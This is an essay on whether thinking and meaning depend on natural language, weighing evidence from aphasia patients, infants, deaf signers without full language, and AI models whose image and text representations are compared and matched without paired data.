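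These scans don't show what form the thoughts take. Monti and colleagues suggest that people may reason with the "logical form" of sentences, an abstract structure that linguists posit behind the spoken words, and that the brain may use this structure far beyond the language network. Logical reasoning would then be language-like even though it happens outside the language areas. So Kean and colleagues have good evidence that people don't reason in strings of English words, but much less evidence about the structure of the thoughts they do reason with. All of these results are compatible with Jerry Fodor's theory of an innate language of thought.

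### Patients who reason badly

Many people with aphasia do reason worse than other people. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, compared 37 people who had aphasia after a left-hemisphere stroke with 23 whose language was normal after such a stroke. In one test, participants arranged pictures, such as the stages of cooking a meal, to tell a story. Those with aphasia earned 35% of the points on average, and the others earned 61%. The two groups did not differ reliably at spotting what was missing from a drawing, which takes less reasoning, or at matching faces.

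Earlier studies by the same group point the same way. The review *Inner Speech* describes one of 107 stroke patients, in which those with aphasia did worse on matrix puzzles, especially puzzles that required relating several features. This difference was associated with damage to the left temporal lobe. In a card-sorting task where the rule changes without warning, Baldo and colleagues found that patients with the most severe language problems had particular difficulty. Nearly all of them understood the task, since only one failed to work out a single rule.

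Kean and colleagues answer that a large stroke often damages both the language areas and neighboring areas that people need for reasoning, so language and reasoning decline together even if neither depends on the other.

Baldo and colleagues' figures support this answer to some extent. The brain damage averaged 136 cubic centimetres in the patients with aphasia and 32 in those without. The researchers adjusted for its size, but that doesn't account for its location. The correlation between understanding speech and ordering pictures was 0.27, so one accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the other. By the test's norms, 5 of the 37 patients with aphasia were seriously impaired at ordering pictures, but 7 were seriously impaired at spotting missing parts, the task that supposedly required less reasoning.

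Baldo and colleagues conclude only that language *supports* complex reasoning, perhaps because people use inner speech to keep track of intermediate steps. Kean and colleagues can accept this. They think words may help people store partial results, but numerals and diagrams can do the same. The two groups still disagree about how much this help matters. Comparing patients who have brain damage of the same size in different places would be more informative than another correlation.

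### Talking while thinking

Researchers can also interfere with language in healthy people. In a verbal interference experiment, people do a task while repeating words or syllables aloud. If they do worse than usual, the task may depend on language. Nedergaard, Wallentin and Lupyan review such studies in *Verbal interference paradigms*.

Doing any two things at once is hard, so to blame language when talking disrupts people's thinking, researchers need to compare it with an equally demanding task that doesn't involve words. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language and thought* describes an experiment in which talking disrupted people's judgements about what someone else wrongly believed, but a task without words didn't. When other researchers matched the two interfering tasks more closely for difficulty, both were about equally disruptive.

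*Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks* points out that studies also differ widely in the words they ask people to repeat. Kean and colleagues add that repeating a syllable mainly uses the brain areas that control speech, not the language network. Such a task may therefore not disrupt the part of language that people supposedly think with.

Interference has a clearer effect on some differences between speakers of different languages. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue. Jonathan Winawer and colleagues found in 2007 that Russian speakers distinguished two blues faster if they had different names, and that this advantage disappeared while the speakers rehearsed a string of digits. *Shared Principles of Individuation Underpin Object–Event Correspondences Cross-Linguistically*, a 2026 paper, says that such differences often disappear under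 verbal interference. So words seem to help people distinguish colours, but people can still tell the blues apart when the words are unavailable.

### Thoughts about the world

A rule for reversing lists of numbers isn't about anything in the outside world. Emanuel Diamant could accept that S.A. found such rules and did sums without language, because he holds that mathematics can describe patterns in data. His thesis is about semantic information, so it matters more whether people with aphasia still have thoughts about things such as lions or lanterns.

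To explain their results, Kean and colleagues suggest that the brain may send problems about the world and problems about abstract relations to different systems. They say natural languages mostly express meanings connected with the world, whereas logic, mathematics and computer code mostly express abstract relations. If the brain does separate the two kinds of problem, language could matter more to beliefs about the world than to logic. Amalric and Dehaene's scans are consistent with this. Statements about history and nature activated temporal and frontal areas that thinking about mathematics did not, and where the language areas responded differently to the two kinds of statement, they responded more to history and nature.

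Some patients can think about the world without grammar. Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal reported in 2000 that a man with severe aphasia could still reason about causes and about what other people think. In 2006 Ian Apperly and colleagues described another patient with severely impaired grammar who could solve false-belief problems, including ones about what one person thinks another believes. These problems require distinguishing what is true from what someone believes, and Davidson saw grasping that distinction as the mark of a creature with beliefs.

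Kean and colleagues also cite scans in which people reasoned about physical objects and other people's thoughts outside the language network. People with aphasia often do well in daily life. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, some play chess or manage their family's money, which takes beliefs about bills and bank balances.

A follower of Diamant could reply that these patients still have many single words, which carry the meaning. But a list of words can't express everything a person may think. "Man", "killed" and "lion" are the same three words whether the man or the lion died. Someone who understands from a picture that the man killed the lion, but can't tell which sentence describes it, has a thought that their remaining language can't express. Such a thought is even harder to explain on Diamant's own account, since he held that meaning comes from whole phrases and stories.

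A follower of Davidson has a better reply, which is that all these patients spoke a language for decades before their injury and may have acquired their concepts by speaking it. A retired pianist who has lost the use of their hands may still understand harmony, but that doesn't show that they could have learned it without ever hearing or playing music. Dolan (2026) reports in *Neuroscientists demonstrate that logical reasoning does not require language* that Kean acknowledges this limit and restricts the conclusion to formal reasoning in adults.

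### Before language, or without it

Infants are the most obvious people to test because they haven't yet learned a language. Kean and colleagues report that children begin to generalise from examples very early, and that psychologists usually describe the representations involved as based on perception and movement. The evidence on deduction is less clear.

In 2018 Nicoló Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues showed infants of 12 and 19 months two objects whose tops looked the same. One went into a cup, with only its top visible, while the other stayed behind a screen. The infants then saw which object was behind the screen, so they could in principle work out which was in the cup. They looked longer if the cup turned out to hold the wrong object. This suggests they reasoned by elimination.

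But in Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey's experiment with stickers in cups, two-and-a-half-year-olds failed to make full use of a similar step. They may have lacked a concept of "or" that language provides. Kean and colleagues mention another explanation, that small children fail because the tasks require too much memory and self-control, which develop slowly. The looking-time result favours this explanation, since looking is less demanding for the child, though longer looking may again show only that the infant noticed a mismatch.

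Speakers of languages with few number words provide a narrower test, because their language is full but lacks one kind of word. Michael Frank and colleagues (2008) reported that the Pirahã of the Brazilian Amazon have no word for any exact number, even "one". Pirahã adults could still match a researcher's row of spools of thread with the same number of balloons while the spools were in view, but they made mistakes when they had to remember the number. So they understood exact matching but lacked a way to store a large number. Kean and colleagues give words this same storage role in reasoning.

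People can also form concepts before they have words for them. Mind Hacks' *Abstract structure need not be based on language* (2005) mentions a group in New Guinea who counted using a fixed series of body parts. When money arrived, they quickly adapted the system to count to higher and higher numbers. However, they already spoke a language, which may have helped.

Few people grow up without any full language. Baldo and colleagues studied a deaf woman, whom they call Chelsea, whose family and doctors had not dealt with her hearing loss. She received hearing aids at 32 and encountered spoken and signed language for the first time, but learned only a limited amount of either. She did well on several tests of spatial ability but much worse on matrix puzzles and on ordering pictures into a story.

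Chelsea's results contrast with those of S.A. and G.S., who did very well on matrices after losing their language. People may need language to learn this kind of reasoning but not to use it afterwards, which would explain both results. But Chelsea is one person, and someone without language also misses most of what others learn from conversation and school, including practice with puzzles on paper. Her case can't separate the effect of lacking language from the effect of missing those things. She also had enough thoughts about her surroundings to do the spatial tests. These are the kind of thoughts the *having* question is about, and Davidson's argument would deny that she had them.

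A little more evidence comes from deaf people in Nicaragua who have never learned a sign language and communicate with gestures they worked out at home. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues tested four such adults in 2011. They had jobs and used money, but when they held up fingers to show how many objects there were, they were often wrong if there were more than three. They seem to have the same difficulty with exact large numbers as the Pirahã. Yet their gestures were about particular things, and holding up four fingers for five objects was wrong. Nobody could have explained these gestures to them in a natural language, although the relatives they communicated with spoke one.

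Other deaf Nicaraguans learned Nicaraguan Sign Language as children when it was still new and had few signs for thinking and believing. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) tested them as adults with a false-belief task that used hardly any language, and they generally failed it. Younger signers, who had learned a richer form of the language, did better. Over the next two years, some of the older group learned more signs for mental states and also improved on the task. This is the best evidence here for Davidson's claim that the concept of belief comes from communication, though all the signers had some language and the groups were small. It is weaker evidence for his claim that a creature must have this concept to have beliefs at all, because the adults who failed still knew where the object was and wrongly assumed that everybody else did too.

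## What language and image models show about meaning

Programs that process data now answer questions about photographs, although Emanuel Diamant predicted in 2010 that data processing would never close the semantic gap between pixels and the objects people see. One of the first big steps was CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million images with their captions. CLIP turns each image and each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its training pushed the embedding of an image towards that of its own caption. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) report in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* that when CLIP ranks a large set of captions by how well they fit a photograph, it puts only about 6 in 10,000 above the right one. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*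 that newer models still fail at some visual tasks that people find simple.

Diamant was therefore wrong about what computers would do. He could still be right about where meaning comes from, because people wrote the captions, and any meaning the models have may come from those people.

### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system can't learn meaning from text alone, however much of it there is. They defined meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which is usually about something outside language.

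Bender and Koller imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and chatting by telegraph. An intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that. Then a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with sticks.

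The octopus argument counts against Diamant too. He wanted people to supply machines with ready-made stories, but in the argument the octopus has plenty of text and still doesn't learn what it means. Bender and Koller also treat programming languages as meaningful, and they take the meaning of a Java program to be the function from inputs to outputs that it computes. So they think meaning requires a connection to something outside the text, in English as much as in Java.

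The octopus story has proved a poor forecast of what language models can do. When Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the bear question, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice. Bender and Koller also thought the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies, since people always have new things to say, but models routinely answer questions nobody has asked before.

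The octopus had only text, but developers also train current models on images, people's ratings of their answers and the results of running code. Bender and Koller accepted that a system could learn some meaning from such data. They also conceded that a collection of Java code gives partial access to meaning if it includes tests that state the right output for a given input. The success of today's models therefore doesn't refute their claim about text alone.

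### Whether a model's words refer

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, object that the text in a model's training data is more than bare form. If ants crawling through sand happened to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", they wouldn't have said anything. Now suppose that Luke, a student, knows of the mathematician Peano only from a one-line article containing that sentence. If Luke texts the sentence to a friend, his message is about Peano, even though it is false because Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete.

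Luke has never met Peano and couldn't tell him from Gödel. His use of the name "Peano" still refers to Peano because he picked it up from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Similarly, someone who can't tell elms from beeches can still say something false by calling an elm a beech. A language model that has read the same article as Luke has as much experience of Peano as he does, so lack of experience can't be what stops the model's use of the name from referring to Peano.

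Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models' words refer, because that depends on whether models belong to the linguistic community, which they leave open. They also set aside whether a model itself refers to anything. Their argument that reference doesn't require experience seems right to me, but it concedes much to those who think meaning needs a natural language, since a model's words would then owe their reference to human speakers. The history of those words, though, goes back to people who dealt with Peano, or with water, so it includes more than words.

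*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two other replies. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, which a model can learn from text. Their examples include "justice", "prime number" and "quark". The reply works best for mathematical concepts, but for "dog" it faces Max Newman's objection to relying on structure alone. Ellie Pavlick thinks researchers should settle the question by studying what is inside the models. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

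### Content that several languages share

A language model's content does not seem to depend on one particular language. If it did, the same thought in English and in Chinese should produce unrelated internal states. A model processes text in a series of layers. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) summarises earlier studies which found that sentences with the same meaning in different languages produce similar states in the middle layers. The states diverge again near the end, where the model has to produce words in one language. In 2025 Jannik Brinkmann and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a state down into thousands of components called features, ideally with one recognisable topic each. They found features for grammatical concepts that very different languages share.

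These features respond to script as well as meaning. The same summary reports that writing the same sentences in Latin letters instead of the language's usual script activates a largely different set of features. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) makes the same point in its title. Some failures to find shared features may come from the tool, since *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders trained only on English tend to miss what languages have in common.

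The evidence supports the conclusion that part of a model's content is not specific to any one language. It can't show that this content is independent of language altogether, because the models learned it from text in natural languages.

### Translating codes without a dictionary

Separate models provide a harder test. Two models can turn the same sentence into lists of numbers that look completely unrelated, because each develops its own code. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tried to translate between such codes without a single example of the same text in both. They gave their program, vec2vec, a million passages in one model's code and a million different passages in another's. It trained as follows:

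1. One network converts each code into a shared intermediate code, and from there into the other model's code.
2. A second network tries to distinguish converted codes from genuine ones, and the first learns to fool it.
3. Further penalties ensure that converting a code there and back returns the original, and that texts with similar codes keep similar codes.

They then tested it on new texts, in batches of 8,192. For each of 20 combinations of models, the nearest genuine code belonged to the right text 82% to 100% of the time. On medical records, which differ greatly from the training passages, accuracy fell as low as 1% for some combinations.

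Training vec2vec was unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. Schnaus and colleagues later ran it on ten pairs of text models and got an average error of 0.41. The error is the share of candidates that rank above the right match, so guessing gives 0.5. Two simpler methods, one of them their own, had errors of almost zero on the same pairs. The codes therefore seem to share a structure, although vec2vec is an unreliable way to find it.

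Those models had all learned from text, much of it English. Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, did the same for two languages. They took 30,000 English and 30,000 Chinese sentences from TED talks, chosen so that neither set contained translations of the other, and fitted a conversion between models' codes for each. On test sentences, the conversion ranked the right Chinese sentence first for 89.5% of the English ones. A similar conversion fitted on true translations did so for 92.9%.

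Bender and Koller had discussed the possibility of accurate translation without paired examples. They admitted that it would seem to contradict their conclusion, and suggested that translating accurately might not require understanding. That is consistent, but it means accepting that text carries a good deal of information about how speakers divide up the world. The text doesn't connect those divisions to actual things.

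### Pictures and words

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which says that as models grow, they converge on the same representation of the world, whether they learn from text or pictures. In one test, they used 1,024 images with captions. For each image, they found the ten most similar images according to an image model. For its caption, they found the ten most similar captions according to a text model. They then counted how many image-caption pairs appeared in both lists.

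In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found an average overlap of 13.5% on this test, where chance would give about 1%. When they increased the number of items to 15 million, the overlap fell to 0.8%. Two image models, or two text models, still overlapped by 35% to 62% in such large collections. In a small collection, both models may match a car with the only other car. With millions of items, the image model finds a car in the same pose, while the text model finds a caption about the same make of car.

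When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, the overlap between image and text models stayed stable as the collection grew. So the models agree on broad categories but arrange items differently within them. Longer captions narrowed the gap, but only up to 100 to 250 words, which suggests missing detail isn't the whole explanation.

The claim that better language models are more like image models is also in dispute. Koepke and colleagues found that recent models no longer follow this trend. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that it persists if the captions are clean and informative. Across 21 language models, overlap with image models correlated at 0.66 with scores on a general knowledge test, but didn't correlate significantly with scores on a mathematics test. The overlap just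 exceeded 30%, compared with about 50% between models of the same kind. This study used only 1,024 items at a time, so it measured the broad agreement that Koepke and colleagues also accept.

Balestriero and LeCun (2026) argue in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* that a model's size matters less than its type of training. Their text model, with 109 million parameters, overlapped more with image models than a language model 660 times larger did. But it was trained on text that people had chosen to accompany 940 million images on the web.

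*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similarity doesn't determine content. If an image model and a text model both place huskies near snow, their agreement doesn't reveal whether either model's representation is about dogs or about winter. This is the disjunction problem again, and more models that agree would not solve it.

### Matching them without captions

Bender and Koller described a second thought experiment, in which a system learns from English text and also has a huge collection of photographs, with nothing connecting the two. Someone then shows it a photograph and asks how many of the dogs are jumping. They called such a test "ridiculous" because the training data lack the information needed to pass it.

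Researchers have since passed an easier version. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, showed that it was feasible for small sets of categories. The 2026 method of Schnaus and colleagues handles whole collections of images and captions:

1. Sort the images into 30 groups by similarity, and do the same with captions of other images.
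2. Pair the groups so that the distances between image groups mirror the distances between caption groups as closely as possible.
3. Use these pairs to guess which captions go with which images, and rotate the image codes to fit.
4. Guess again with the rotated codes, and repeat 100 times.

The average error was 0.154, much lower than guessing would give but much higher than CLIP's. It was 0.236 when the images and captions came from different collections. With the resulting map, models sorted small photographs into ten named categories with 47.4% accuracy on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

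When Yin and colleagues ran this method, the error exceeded 0.05 in 68 of 105 runs. They did better by first combining the codes of several image models, and likewise those of several text models. None of their 105 runs failed. On ten image classification tests, their average accuracy was 19.6%, compared with 24.7% for a rotation that had used over 41,000 true image-caption pairs. Their method didn't work for every kind of data, however:

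| Material | Error, one model on each side | Error, combined models | Error with true pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs and captions | 0.146 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| English and Chinese sentences | 0.277 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Medical scans and captions | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Molecules and descriptions | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.06 |

In the last two rows, the method did no better than guessing, and its wrong matches scored better by its own criterion than the matches from true pairs. This is a practical case of Hilary Putnam's argument that one can swap what symbols stand for without changing the structure. For everyday photographs, the structure is distinctive enough to pick out roughly the right match, but for scans and molecules, a wrong match fits better.

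The results for photographs still bear on the *fixing* question. Nobody labelled photographs as "dog" for the image model, yet its groups lined up with the words. But a rotation gets only the categories right, and only roughly. The method is still far from capturing details such as how many dogs are jumping. Gideoni and colleagues argue that scaling up will never fully align image and text codes.

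Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether the codes also function the same way inside the models. For each word, they calculated the change to a model's internal state that most increases its tendency to produce that word. Using 1,446 words, they fitted a rotation that maps these changes in a language model trained only on text onto those in a model that answers questions about images. They then subtracted the change for "dog" from the change for "elephant" in the text-only model, rotated the result, and added it to the second model's internal state for a photograph of a dog. This changed the second model's answer from "dog" to "elephant".

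The second model had learned from images paired with text, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 19 image classifiers that had never received any text. A word's rotated code raised the score of the matching category above almost all others, even for categories not used to fit the rotation. This is better evidence than similarity alone, because it shows that the matched codes have matching effects. But the classifiers had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories that people had defined and that correspond to English nouns.

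### Training with no human language

The cleanest test of whether meaning needs a natural language would use a system trained with no human language at all, and some image models come close. DINOv3, Franca and I-JEPA learned from images without captions or category labels. I-JEPA learns to predict the code for a hidden part of an image from the visible parts. Even without captions or labels, these models give similar codes to photographs of the same kind of thing, and the matching experiments above relied on such codes. In 2010 Diamant attacked the American defence research agency DARPA for seeking algorithms that would learn from unlabelled data roughly as these models do.

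People still influenced these models by taking the photographs and deciding what to put in the middle of them. It is also unclear what would count as a mistake. A model that places a wolf among the dogs may still have predicted the hidden parts of the picture well, which is what it was trained to do. On the *having* question, these models show that useful categories can form without words, but they give only weak evidence of states that can be false.

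AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is stronger evidence that meaning doesn't need a natural language. It started with the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself, without human games or commentary. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported that many concepts human players use can be read from its internal states. AlphaZero also estimates who will win from a given position. If it rates a lost position as winning, the estimate is wrong, and its training corrected such errors. It is natural to say that such an estimate is about the position and false, though AlphaZero's training used no natural language.

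Diamant could reply that chess is a kind of mathematics, and that he never denied mathematics can describe chess positions. Neither AlphaZero nor an image model is an ideal test, because AlphaZero can be wrong only about a game, and image models, which deal with the everyday world, have little to be wrong about. A robot that learned entirely from its own attempts to move things around a room would come closer, although engineers would still have to choose what counted as success.
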